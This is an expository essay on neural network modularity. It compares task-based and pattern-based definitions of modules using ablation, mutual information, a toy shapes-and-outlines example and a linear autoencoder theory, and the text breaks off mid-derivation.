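# Task-based and pattern-based definitions of modules in neural representations

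## What a module is, and the two definitions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many simple computing elements. Researchers call a network modular when different parts do different jobs. Biologists and engineers use the word similarly, but Sun and Guyon's survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) found no agreed definition. Researchers disagree partly about how to name the jobs. Some tie each part to a class, a task or a subject area, and others to a pattern that recurs in the input and may serve many classes.

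Suppose an image classifier takes in a photograph and outputs one of a hundred labels, called classes, such as "dog", "bicycle" or "wagon". The classifier is a neural network made of layers, and each layer is made of units. A unit is an artificial neuron that adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and outputs a single number. A layer of 500 units therefore produces 500 numbers for each photograph, and this list, treated as a vector, is the layer's representation of the photograph.

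A pattern is a property that recurs across many inputs, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. Wheels appear in photographs of both bicycles and wagons, so sorting the photographs by pattern gives different groups from sorting them by class. A task is an input-output mapping on which someone trains or tests the network. This classifier has only one task, although it has a hundred classes. A domain is a broad subject area of the data. The term matters most for language models, whose training text covers fields such as biology and computer code.

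What a part of the classifier does may also depend on its depth. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, earlier layers learn edges and textures while later layers capture more abstract features, according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). The classifier's output layer has one unit per class, so it is divided by class by design. How the layers between input and output divide the task is an open question.

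### Structural and functional modularity

One way to look for parts is to look at the wiring. A network has structural modularity when its units fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between groups, which is how Amer and Maul, in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), describe the partitioning problem. It has functional modularity when separate parts do separable jobs. Measuring the wiring is straightforward. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a standard score from graph theory, adapted to connections that have a direction:

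$$Q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{ij}\,(A_{ij} - P_{ij})\,\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

Here $M$ is the number of connections, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 if not, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that they would be connected if the network were rewired at random with each unit keeping the same number of connections. The last factor is 1 when both units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. $Q$ measures how far the connections inside groups exceed what chance would produce. For two equal groups with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, $Q$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$, which falls from 0.5 when the groups share no connections ($p=0$) to 0 when they are fully interconnected ($p=1$).

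Béna and Goodman then tested whether networks with high $Q$ are also functionally modular. They built a network from two densely wired sub-networks of 100 units each and showed each sub-network its own handwritten digit. The whole network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the halves and measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining a narrow readout from each half, by finding which weights mattered for each digit, and by correlating each half's activity with each digit.

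All three scores rose with $Q$, but not by much until $Q$ was high. Two of them stayed low until $Q$ passed 0.49, when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections remained. The weight-based score rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, where more than four fifths of the possible cross-connections are missing, the network could show little or no specialisation. These results come from one small architecture on one toy problem, so the thresholds may not carry over to other networks. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that clustered wiring does not imply separate jobs.

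### The two definitions

Béna and Goodman could score specialisation because they had fixed the jobs beforehand. Each job was to recognise a particular digit. Nobody has a list of jobs for a network that learned from ordinary photographs, and the task-based and pattern-based definitions are two ways of writing one.

Under the task-based definition, a module is the part of a network that serves one class, task or domain. To test whether a group of units is a module, an experimenter disables it and measures $\Delta_c$, the accuracy that the classifier loses on photographs of class $c$. The group is a module for bicycles if $\Delta_{\text{bicycle}}$ is large and $\Delta_c$ is close to zero for each of the other ninety-nine classes. For a network with several tasks or domains, the experimenter compares the losses across those instead. This classifier has only one task, so a module for that task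 would be the whole network, and the definition can divide the network only by class.

Under the pattern-based definition, a module is the part of a network that represents one recurring pattern, regardless of which classes or tasks involve it. Part of a network qualifies if its activity tracks the pattern across all classes. For example, a wheel module would respond to the wheels of both bicycles and wagons, but would not respond to a bicycle whose wheels are out of the frame.

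Mutual information gives "tracks" a number. It is how many bits, on average, knowing one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Let $X$ be whether the group is active and $Y$ whether the photograph shows a wheel, and suppose half the photographs show one. If the group is active exactly when a wheel is visible, the mutual information is 1 bit. If its activity matches the presence of a wheel in 90% of photographs, with errors equally common in both directions, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If activity and wheels are independent, every logarithm is $\log_2 1$ and the sum is zero. The maximum depends on how common the pattern is. When only one photograph in ten shows a wheel, even perfect tracking gives only about 0.47 bits, because there is less uncertainty about whether a wheel is present.

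The phrase "across all classes" distinguishes groups that respond to a pattern from groups that respond to a class containing it. If every bicycle in a collection shows its wheels and nothing else has any, a group that responds to bicycles carries exactly as much information about wheels as a group that responds to wheels. To tell them apart, one has to compute the mutual information within each class, $I(X;Y \mid \text{class} = c)$, using classes where some photographs show a wheel and others don't. This value is zero for a group that only signals the class.

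The two definitions can pick out the same units. If stripes occurred only on zebras, and the classifier relied on them, a stripe module and a zebra module would be hard to distinguish. The definitions differ when several categories share a pattern. Disabling a wheel module would probably impair recognition of both bicycles and wagons, so its units would count as a module only under the pattern-based definition.

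Sun and Guyon report work close to each definition, but don't present the two as rivals. In their discussion of tasks, they describe a method by Csordás and colleagues that looks for the subsets of parameters "solely responsible for individual classes". Later they discuss research on disentangled representations, which aims to recover the hidden factors that generated the data. In that research, a representation is modular when each of its dimensions conveys information about at most one factor. A generative factor, such as an object's colour or position, is a broader notion than a pattern, but both belong to the input rather than the label.

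### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what it can no longer do. The experimenter removes the part or overwrites its activity, often with zeros. A single ablation proves little, because some classes are harder than others. If disabling group A ruins performance on bicycles but not on dogs, bicycles may just be the harder class, which any damage would affect first.

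A double dissociation rules out that explanation. Ablating group A impairs performance on bicycles but not dogs, and ablating group B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists relied on this pattern long before anyone applied it to artificial networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes how brain lesions can take away face recognition, colour vision or motion perception in people who are otherwise cognitively normal. Such cases suggest that each ability has its own machinery.

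However, a module is usually only one of several candidate explanations for a given double dissociation, as the philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (2007), drawing on earlier work by Plaut. A double dissociation also concerns just two functions. Ablating one group might stop the network from recognizing bicycles but not dogs, and ablating another might do the reverse, while both ablations also ruin its recognition of the other ninety-eight classes. Neither group would then meet the task-based definition. The same kind of experiment can also test for pattern-based modules, with a different list of functions. One could ablate a supposed wheel group and a supposed fur group and measure whether the network can still use wheels and fur.

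### Mixed selectivity and subspaces

So far, "a part of the network" has meant a group of units. Units often do not sort neatly into groups, because a unit can have mixed selectivity, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties or takes part in several tasks.

Suppose one unit's activity is $w + f$ and another's is $w - f$, where $w$ is the strength of wheels in a photograph and $f$ is the strength of fur. Both units respond to both patterns. Ablating the first unit leaves only $w - f$, which is zero both for a photograph with neither pattern and for one with equal amounts of each, so the ablation damages the representation of both wheels and fur. But half the sum of the two activities is $w$ and half the difference is $f$, so the patterns are perfectly separate along directions that combine the units. Such directions span a subspace, and an experimenter can ablate a subspace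 just as well as a unit. Erasing the direction in which both activities rise equally removes $w$ and leaves $f$ unchanged.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether real networks hide modules in this way. They trained recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, on eleven tasks from cognitive science. They compared two of these tasks that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. Some networks used the softplus activation function (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output), and others used tanh. By a measure of how much each unit's activity varied in each task, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

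The contrast was wider under ablation. When the experimenters ablated groups of units, the softplus networks scored 0.59 on a measure of double dissociation that accounts for collateral damage, and the tanh networks scored 0.00. The tanh networks' score rose to 0.37 when the experimenters searched for a rotation of the representation and ablated subspaces instead, and to 0.47 when they used a more flexible linear transformation. The absence of specialised units therefore did not prove that the two tasks shared all their mechanisms.

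The paper's results for pretrained vision and language models are weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the syntax and meaning of sentences. They judged success by retrieval, checking, for example, whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style. In one vision model, neighbours in the style subspace shared an image's style about 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. When the method could only regroup whole units, the ratio was 1.1. These results show that the information is separable, but testing whether the models use it separately requires ablation, which Saha and colleagues name as a next step for these models. In every case, the search also began with two named functions, so it could confirm a division the researchers proposed but could not discover a new one.

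### An older form of the question

Psychologists and philosophers were arguing over how to name a module's job well before deep learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places modern accounts of mental modules in the tradition of faculty psychology, which goes back to antiquity and counts Aristotle and Descartes among its advocates. The current debate starts with Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor listed nine typical features of a module:

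- domain specificity, meaning a restricted subject matter
- mandatory operation
- limited access for the rest of the mind to its inner workings
- speed
- informational encapsulation, meaning that it cannot draw on knowledge stored elsewhere
- "shallow" outputs, cheap to compute and fairly general
- a fixed neural architecture
- characteristic patterns of breakdown
- a characteristic course of development

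Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features to an interesting degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats encapsulation as the feature closest to essential in his account. The standard example of encapsulation is a visual illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

Later writers disagreed about which feature matters most. According to Butterfill, Max Coltheart thought Fodor should simply have defined a module as a cognitive system "whose application is domain specific", Peter Carruthers denied that all modules are domain specific, and Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie considered encapsulation the essential feature. Butterfill objects that a list of properties cannot settle such a dispute, because it leaves out why those properties should occur together.

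Writers on domain specificity disagree about what a domain is, and their debate partly resembles the one about modules in neural networks. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation and treat domain specificity as a consequence of it. They reject domains in the everyday sense of topics, because they think a brain system can select its inputs only by their formal properties. On their account, an edge detector in the visual system is a specialised system like any other. Their view is close to the pattern-based definition. In *Making sense of domain specificity* (2023), Margolis and Laurence understand a domain as a subject matter, which sounds more like the task-based definition. Yet they also accept edge detectors as domain specific, because a domain can be as narrow as one likes.

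Margolis and Laurence point out that even if every creature with a heart also had kidneys, a mechanism for representing creatures with hearts would have a different domain from one for representing creatures with kidneys. The same problem arises with wheels and bicycles in a dataset where they always occur together. Margolis and Laurence also hold that domains reflect the categories a mind treats as natural, which need not be the categories of science. If something similar is true of trained networks, there is no special reason to think that the labels people wrote for the dataset are the right list of jobs.

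### What the choice decides

Sun and Guyon classify uses of "modularity" in deep learning by what is divided. Data modularity is the division of a dataset into groups, for instance by class. Task modularity is the division of a task into sub-tasks, and model modularity is the division of a network into identifiable parts. They leave open whether divisions in the data correspond directly to divisions in the model. The two definitions of a module are different guesses about that correspondence. Under the task-based definition, the parts of the model would correspond to classes, tasks and domains, and under the pattern-based definition, they would correspond to the patterns that make up the inputs.

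In interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, a researcher's guess about what a module is determines how they search for one. A researcher who holds the task-based definition sorts the data by label, ablates groups of units and looks for damage confined to one label. In a classifier built on shared edges, curves and wheels, each ablation would hurt many classes a little, and the researcher would report that the network has no modules. A colleague who labels the same photographs by pattern could find dozens. In a network that keeps its classes apart but mixes the patterns within each, the task-based search could find modules that the pattern-based search misses. The same ambiguity affects the areas of visual cortex that respond to faces, and the "experts" in some language models, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens.

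The purpose of the search also matters. Someone who wants to correct one behaviour of a network without disturbing the others needs parts that each serve one sub-task. Sun and Guyon call this kind of decomposability a prerequisite for model editing. A cleanly separated wheel detector is little help to someone who wants the network to forget bicycles but keep wagons, though it may be what a researcher needs to explain why the network mistook a wagon for a bicycle.

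## The argument for recurring patterns and the objections to it

The pattern-based definition ties a network's parts to regularities in its input. The case for it is that those regularities outlast any particular list of labels:

1. Different classes share parts, as bicycles and wagons share wheels.
2. A network can learn a shared part once and reuse it for every class that contains it.
3. People choose the list of classes, and they can change it while the regularities in the input stay the same.
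4. Therefore the stable unit in a network, the one worth calling a module, is the part that represents a recurring pattern.

Separate works, mostly written for other purposes, support the premises. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) indirectly supports the claim that classes share parts. Modular networks outperform non-modular ones on tasks from visual question answering to robotics, and the paper reports the usual explanation that they better model the "compositional and combinatorial structure of real-world problems". A problem has compositional structure when a limited set of parts recurs in many combinations. The support is indirect because the paper also describes a theoretical explanation of the gains as elusive. Even if modules improve performance, an ordinary network may not form them.

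*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) discusses how a network could represent separate objects, and treats an object as modular if it is "self-contained and reusable independent of context". Reuse could reduce the number of detectors a network needs. If $k$ yes-or-no patterns combine freely, they produce $2^k$ combinations, so with ten patterns a network could have ten pattern detectors instead of 1,024 detectors that each recognise one combination. Pattern detectors also get more training examples, because every photograph of a wheel helps to train the wheel detector, whatever the photograph's label. But the network still has to learn which combinations go with which labels.

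People clearly choose the classes, since someone can split "dog" into a hundred breeds, or merge bicycles and wagons into "wheeled vehicles", without changing the images. However, the argument uses this premise about the data to draw a conclusion about the network. A network trained to tell breeds apart may learn details of ears and muzzles that a network trained on "dog" doesn't need. The argument therefore also assumes that networks build their parts around the same regularities whatever labels they train on, which only experiments can test.

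### Circles, squares and outlines

A small example shows where the two definitions agree and differ. A network receives drawings of circles and squares, each with a thin or thick outline. The four combinations are equally common, so knowing the shape gives no information about the outline's thickness. One group of units, A, encodes the shape, and another, B, encodes the thickness. The rest of the network computes its output from A and B. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) calls representations like this aligned, meaning that different groups of neurons encode different task variables.

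Suppose first that there are four classes, one for each combination. The label $L$ then contains 2 bits of information. Each of A's two states goes with two of the labels, so four pairs of state and label occur, each with probability $\frac14$. If A and the label were independent, each pair would have probability $\frac12\cdot\frac14=\frac18$. The mutual information is therefore

$$I(A;L)=4\cdot\tfrac14\,\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/8}=1\text{ bit}.$$

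Group A supplies the half of the label that concerns shape, and B supplies the other half.

The result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the group's activity. One option is a random value, "circle" or "square" with equal probability. Another is to fix the group at a single value for every drawing. These are the accuracies on each class:

| Class | A random | A fixed at "circle" | B fixed at "thin" |
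|---|---|---|---|
| Thin circle | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Thick circle | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Thin square | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Thick square | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Random replacement lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points for every class, so A does not look like a module for any class. Fixing A at "circle" leaves accuracy on circles unchanged and reduces accuracy on squares to zero, so A looks like the network's square module. Average accuracy is 50% in both cases. The difference matters because experimenters often overwrite activity with zeros. If A is silent for circles and active for squares, this is the same as fixing it at "circle".

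Fixed values can even produce a false double dissociation. Suppose a researcher tests only thick circles and thin squares. Fixing A at "circle" ruins performance on thin squares and spares thick circles, while fixing B at "thin" does the reverse. The network then appears to have a module for each class, although it has none. Random replacement reveals the mistake because it harms both classes equally, whichever group the researcher replaces.

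With the same drawings, the network could instead have two tasks, reporting the shape and reporting the outline. Replacing A with random values would then reduce accuracy on the shape task to 50%, which is chance, and leave the outline task at 100%. Replacing B would do the reverse. This is a genuine double dissociation, but A and B are modules under both definitions because each task depends on exactly one pattern, so tasks of this kind cannot show which definition is right. The same is true of the two unrelated tasks that Saha and colleagues separated in their recurrent networks, where a module for a task would also be a module for whatever that task requires.

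In the final case, the network has a single yes-or-no label, the exclusive-or of shape and outline. Circles with thin outlines and squares with thick outlines are "yes", and the other two combinations are "no". Half of all circles are "yes" and so are half of all squares, so A alone carries 0 bits about the label. B alone also carries 0 bits, but together they carry 1 bit, which determines the label completely. Replacing A with random values drops accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though A alone doesn't help predict the label.

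A search for parts that carry information about the label would therefore miss both groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which groups units by comparing them two at a time. Variables can be independent in every pair and still depend on one another as a group, as is the case with shape, outline and the exclusive-or label.

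Fixing A at "circle" no longer makes A look like a class module either. The network gets every circle right and every square wrong, but each label covers one kind of circle and one kind of square, so accuracy is 50% on both "yes" and "no" drawings. No part smaller than the whole network serves one label or one task, so the network has no smaller modules under the task-based definition, but it still has two under the pattern-based definition. Within each label, A distinguishes circles from squares perfectly, so $I(A;\text{shape}\mid L)$ is 1 bit.

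The drawings and the two groups were the same in all three cases. Under the task-based definition, A and B were modules only when the network had two tasks, while under the pattern-based definition they were modules in every case. Proponents of the pattern-based definition claim this stability for patterns. But the example assumes that A and B stay the same when the labels change, and a critic would want that demonstrated.

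### Too many patterns

An input has endlessly many recurring properties, and most are uninteresting. Even the four kinds of drawing form sixteen possible sets, each corresponding to a property. If a property and its absence count as one, and the property that every drawing has is left out, seven remain: shape, outline, the exclusive-or of the two, and membership in each of the four combinations of shape and outline. With a hundred kinds of drawing, the same count gives about $6\times10^{29}$ properties.

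The pattern-based definition could be empty unless something restricts which patterns count. Any group of units that is active for some inputs and inactive for others perfectly tracks at least one property, namely the property of activating that group, so every such group would be a module.

Mutual information cannot supply the restriction. If shape $s$ and outline $o$ are each 0 or 1, and $m = s\oplus o$ is their exclusive-or, then $s = o\oplus m$ as well. The three variables are pairwise independent, and any two determine the third. One could therefore describe the drawings by outline and $m$ and treat shape as the derived property, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer the ordinary description by shape and outline.

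A defender of patterns has to appeal to other criteria, and *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests two in its account of objects. A good object should carry little information, so that it is easy to reuse, and it should have internal structure that makes it predictable. A circle does well on both. Someone who sees part of the curve can predict the rest, whatever the thickness of the line, and the idea of a circle still applies to new drawings in colour or with dotted outlines. Knowing $m$ alone does not help to predict any part of the drawing, and $m$ is meaningless for a drawing without an outline.

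These criteria rule out most contrived properties, but they do not yield a unique list of patterns. According to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, the trade-off between them produces a "Pareto front of valid decompositions", a set of options in which improving on one criterion means doing worse on the other. In the paper's example, a picture of three balloons in front of a forest, one could treat each balloon as an object, which makes reuse easy, or treat the bunch as one object. Two researchers could therefore divide the same images into different patterns, and then disagree about which groups of units are modules, without either being wrong.

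The task-based definition has a similar problem, which is easier to overlook. There are fifteen ways to sort four kinds of drawing into classes, and the drawings give no reason to prefer one. The difference is that a task-based experiment starts from a definite list of classes, written down before training, although the list may have little to do with how the network works.

### Responses without a use

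A group of units can respond reliably to a pattern without contributing to the network's output. Suppose the network from the example is trained only to report outlines, and group A still encodes shape, perhaps as a leftover from earlier training. A carries 1 bit about shape, so it meets the pattern-based definition, but ablating it doesn't change the network's output. Calling A a module for shape seems wrong if a module is supposed to have a function.

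Saha and colleagues make a similar complaint about selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds more to one function than to another. They treat selectivity as a stand-in for the evidence that matters, which is how disrupting part of the network affects each function. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) describes how responses can mislead in the other direction. If two tasks share units, an observer analysing the units' activity will find information about both tasks and conclude that the network uses a distributed code, with no separate modules. According to the paper, the observer should interpret these patterns as emerging from the network as a whole.

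Lange and colleagues showed that this problem occurs in practice. They sorted the units of 249 small networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits, into clusters of similar units. Some of their measures counted two units as similar if changes in the input affected both in similar ways (upstream similarity). Others counted units as similar if they influenced the output in similar ways (downstream similarity). The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other, so the modules found in these networks depended on which kind of similarity was used.

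Upstream and downstream similarity only roughly match the pattern-based and task-based definitions, because the upstream measures use the inputs in the test data without a list of patterns, and the downstream measures use the network's output or error without isolating one class. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that handwritten digits may lack the kind of structure that would make a modular solution useful. Even so, their result counts against any defence of the pattern-based definition that assumes a group with a clear response must have a correspondingly clear effect.

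The reply can draw on the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's distinction between a mental module's actual domain, the inputs that in fact trigger it, and its proper domain, the category of things it exists to detect. The actual domain is usually an imperfect guide to the proper one. A group of units for wheels might also respond to clocks and dinner plates, but its proper domain would still be wheels if detecting wheels is what made the group useful during training. Sperber treats mental modules as biological modules whose function is to inform the organism. Training could give groups of units in artificial networks comparable functions, because it changes connections in ways that reduce error. On this account, the idle group A has an actual domain but no proper one, so it is not a module.

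One could build this into the pattern-based definition by counting a group as a module only if it tracks a pattern and ablating it impairs something that depends on the pattern. Group A would then be a module in the exclusive-or network but not in the network that reports outlines. However, whether A is a module would depend on the task, which gives up some of the stability that was supposed to be the advantage of patterns. The description of A would remain stable, because A encodes shape in every version of the example and the task determines only whether the network uses it.

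Alternatively, each definition may suit a different part of the network. Early parts might be best described by the inputs they represent, and late parts by the outputs they help to produce. An edge detector near the input affects the output through so many later steps that a description of its effects would be far too complicated. Near the output, describing effects can be simpler. In a robot, dozens of unrelated situations might activate a group of units that makes it walk, and "walking" is a much shorter description than a list of those situations. A shared behaviour would then play the same role for outputs as a shared pattern does for inputs.

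On this view, where the change happens depends on the network. An image classifier takes in thousands of pixel values and outputs a label describing the image, so almost all of it would belong to the input side. A network that turns random noise into a picture would belong mostly to the output side. This division by depth is an untested theoretical conjecture. The comparison by Lange and colleagues cannot test it, because they report the agreement between upstream and downstream clusters as an average over both hidden layers.

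### Patterns inside patterns

Patterns contain other patterns. A spoke is part of a wheel, which is part of a bicycle, and bicycles recur across photographs just as wheels do. A class can therefore be a large pattern, and the task-based definition may look like the pattern-based one applied to large patterns.

The philosopher Guillaume Beaulac raises the same difficulty for theories of the mind in *Back to the Fodor-modules* (2014). He points out that the number of modules in a theory depends on how finely the theory divides domains. Vision probably involves many modules, but it is unclear whether detectors for horizontal and vertical lines are two types of module or one, the edge detector. He thinks the choice would considerably change the description of the visual system, and that the right level of detail is largely an empirical question.

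Mutual information can partly show whether a single group of units responds to edges in general or to a particular orientation. If the group responds to edges in general, its activity carries information about whether an edge is present but, given that one is, none about its orientation. If it responds to horizontal lines, its activity also carries some information about orientation. A large group that contains both horizontal and vertical detectors is harder to classify. It carries information about both edges and orientation, so an experimenter could describe it as one module or two. Ablation can help here. If removing some units impairs the detection of horizontal lines but not vertical ones, and removing others does the reverse, the group divides at the finer level. It may still act as one module in a later step that uses only the locations of edges.

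A defender of the pattern-based definition can accept that modules may contain other modules. Organs are made of tissues, which are made of cells, and organs are still real. A wheel module could likewise contain a spoke module. But then we can't say how many modules a network has without specifying a level.

Only some classes are large patterns. Bicycles look enough alike that a bicycle detector could meet either definition. In the exclusive-or example, the "yes" drawings share no visible feature that distinguishes them from the "no" drawings. The same can be true of everyday labels. Photographs labelled "gift" might show books, watches and bottles of wine, which belong together because of what people do with them. A network could still learn the label, but it would have to connect several unrelated patterns to it.

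Changing the labels could help decide between the definitions even for bicycles. A researcher could merge bicycles and wagons into one class, train a new network on the same photographs, and look for a group that still responds only to bicycles. If one appeared, the label "bicycle" could not have created it. A group that appeared only when "bicycle" was a label would favour the task-based definition, at least for that class.

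### What users want from a module

People who use a network usually care about its abilities, and may want to remove one or move it into a new system. To them, a definition that counts wheel detectors as modules may seem to pick out the wrong things.

Several engineering projects start from this concern. In gradient routing, a training method by Cloud and colleagues, the designers decide in advance which task each expert, or sub-network, will specialise in. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the method's inventors list among its benefits that a user can selectively remove the ability to do a particular task. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha trained networks with a penalty on interactions between clusters of units. The resulting clusters learned separate, smaller circuits for the labels of CIFAR-10,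 a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

A network's ability to reuse what it has learned does not by itself favour patterns over classes. A wheel detector can be reused across classes, but a bicycle detector can also be reused in other networks that need to recognise bicycles. Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, want modules for specific tasks so that engineers can combine them instead of training each new network from scratch. They cite a method by Lu and Ito that divides a classification problem with $K$ classes into modules that each distinguish one class from all the others, and then combines them. But they acknowledge that precise modules are difficult to build for every task. They also measured how clustered the wiring of trained networks was, and concluded that its relation to task-specific parts "isn't quite apparent".

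In the example with the drawings, no fixed setting of pattern module A, B or both removes exactly one class. Suppose the four-class network has to forget thick circles and keep the other three classes. Fixing A at "square" removes thick circles but also thin ones, and fixing B at "thin" removes thick circles but also thick squares. The user would have to change the later step that combines shape and outline into a label. The network can recognise thick circles, but no part of it before that step is used only for that.

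A defender of patterns can reply that if ordinary networks mostly share their parts, that is a fact about the networks, and a user's wish for separate abilities does not change it. The sensible response is then to train networks differently, as gradient routing does. Golechha reports that pretrained models were "highly unclusterable" before the new training method was applied, which suggests that convenient divisions do not appear unless training encourages them. However, the result concerns clusters in general, so it does not show that those models contained pattern modules instead.

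Pattern modules explain errors better than task-based modules do. If the network confuses thin squares with thin circles because of a fault in A, we can expect it to confuse thick squares with thick circles too. When the goal is to remove an ability, the right target is a task-based module, though the network may not contain one.

### Modules as operations

The exclusive-or network needs something that neither definition describes well, because it cannot compute the label directly from a weighted sum of shape and outline. Write shape and outline as $s$ and $o$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with $+1$ for circles and thick outlines. The sum $w_1 s + w_2 o + b$ would have to be positive for thin circles $(1,-1)$ and thick squares $(-1,1)$, and negative for thick circles $(1,1)$ and thin squares $(-1,-1)$. Adding the two positive cases gives $2b>0$, and adding the two negative cases gives $2b<0$, so no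 choice of weights can satisfy all four cases.

The same sum can produce fourteen of the sixteen possible sets of yes-or-no answers to the four drawings, all except the exclusive-or and its opposite. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* uses "flexibility" to mean how many such input-output mappings a simple readout can draw from a representation. A representation that only keeps shape and outline in separate groups is slightly less than fully flexible, so the network needs additional units that combine them.

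These further units are most naturally described as comparing two values and signaling whether exactly one is present. They could also be said to represent a pattern, the exclusive-or of shape and outline, but the pattern-based definition had to exclude contrived properties of that sort. Saying that they serve the task doesn't distinguish them from everything else in the network. This suggests a third option, which is to define a module by the operation it performs.

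Barrett and Kurzban defend a version of this idea for the mind. Like the psychologist Steven Pinker, they would define a module by what it does with its input. One of their examples is a system that counts objects. Other systems must first divide its input into objects, but these could be dogs, wheels or circles, so counting is neither a pattern in the input nor a class.

Following earlier work by Barrett, Barrett and Kurzban also distinguish between the information a system can access and the information it can process. A system that infers how often events happen might have access to information from all over the mind but process only information in the form of frequencies. If part of an artificial network worked like this, it would look unspecialised to a researcher who sorted its inputs by subject, because it would be active for many subjects. It would still be specialised in the format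 it accepts and in how it processes that input.

Some evidence from artificial networks fits the idea that tasks share operations. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), the experimenters trained networks on several rules at once, including five for calculating with binary sequences, and extracted a subnetwork for each rule. The subnetworks retained more accuracy on their own rule than on the others, but they also retained some accuracy on the others, by an amount that varied between families of tasks. The paper attributes this variation to differences in how much the underlying transformations overlap. Two rules that apply to the same kind of sequence can share a calculation even if no distinctive pattern in the input connects them. The neuroscientist Laura Driscoll described a similar hypothesis about brains to The Transmitter, in which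 animals learn through a sequence of tasks by reusing components called motifs.

If modules are defined by their operations, everything counts as a module, because everything performs some operation. A wheel detector detects wheels, and an output unit for bicycles determines whether the photograph shows a bicycle. Barrett and Kurzban accept this consequence. They think the question of what a system computes matters more than whether it is modular.

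Beaulac objects that such a broad notion tells researchers too little. He draws an analogy with chemistry, where learning that a substance is oxygen reveals many more of its properties than learning that it is a non-metal. If "module" means only a process with a function, discovering that a process is a module hardly adds to what one knew. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, propose giving up the concept in that field. They note that some researchers have ignored earlier attempts to clarify the term's functional meaning.

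For artificial networks, the operation-based definition becomes informative when a researcher names the operation and predicts where else it will appear. If a group of units compares shape with outline, the researcher can test whether the same group also compares colour with size when the network has to make both comparisons. If ablating the group disrupts both comparisons but leaves the network able to report shape, outline, colour and size separately, then "comparison" describes the group better than any one pattern or task does. If the network instead uses a different group for each comparison, "comparison" is only the researcher's label for several unrelated parts.

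## Theory of when a network keeps input factors apart

The shape-and-outline example assumed that one group of units encoded shape and another encoded thickness. A real network could instead encode both across all its units. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out, for a simplified network, exactly which datasets lead to separate units and which lead to mixed selectivity.

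### A network that pays for activity

The simplified network is a linear autoencoder. It encodes its input in the activity of a layer of units and reconstructs the input from that activity, using only weighted sums and constants. Its inputs are called sources. A source is a number that varies across the dataset, such as the size of a wheel or its horizontal position. If $s$ is the list of sources and $z$ the list of unit activities, then

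$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}},\qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}},\qquad z \ge 0.$$

The network has to reconstruct every source exactly, and no activity can be negative, just as a biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Many networks meet these requirements. The theory concerns the cheapest of them, the one that minimises

$$\langle \lVert z\rVert^2\rangle + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right),$$

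where the angle brackets denote an average over the dataset and $\lambda$ sets the price of weights relative to activity. Ordinary deep learning has rough counterparts to both constraints. The common ReLU activation function replaces negative values with zero, and weight decay penalises large weights.

Dorrell and colleagues call the representation modular if each unit's activity depends on at most one source.

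### Why mixing can save or waste energy

A unit has to add a constant, its bias, to the weighted sum to keep its activity from falling below zero. A larger bias raises its activity on every input, so the smallest bias that works keeps activity lowest.

Take two uncorrelated sources, each with an average of zero. Suppose a unit that encodes only $s_1$ needs a bias of $b_1$, a unit that encodes only $s_2$ needs $b_2$, and a unit that encodes their sum needs $b$. The part of the energy that comes from variation in the sources is the same either way, so only the biases matter. The mixed unit is cheaper when

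$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2.$$

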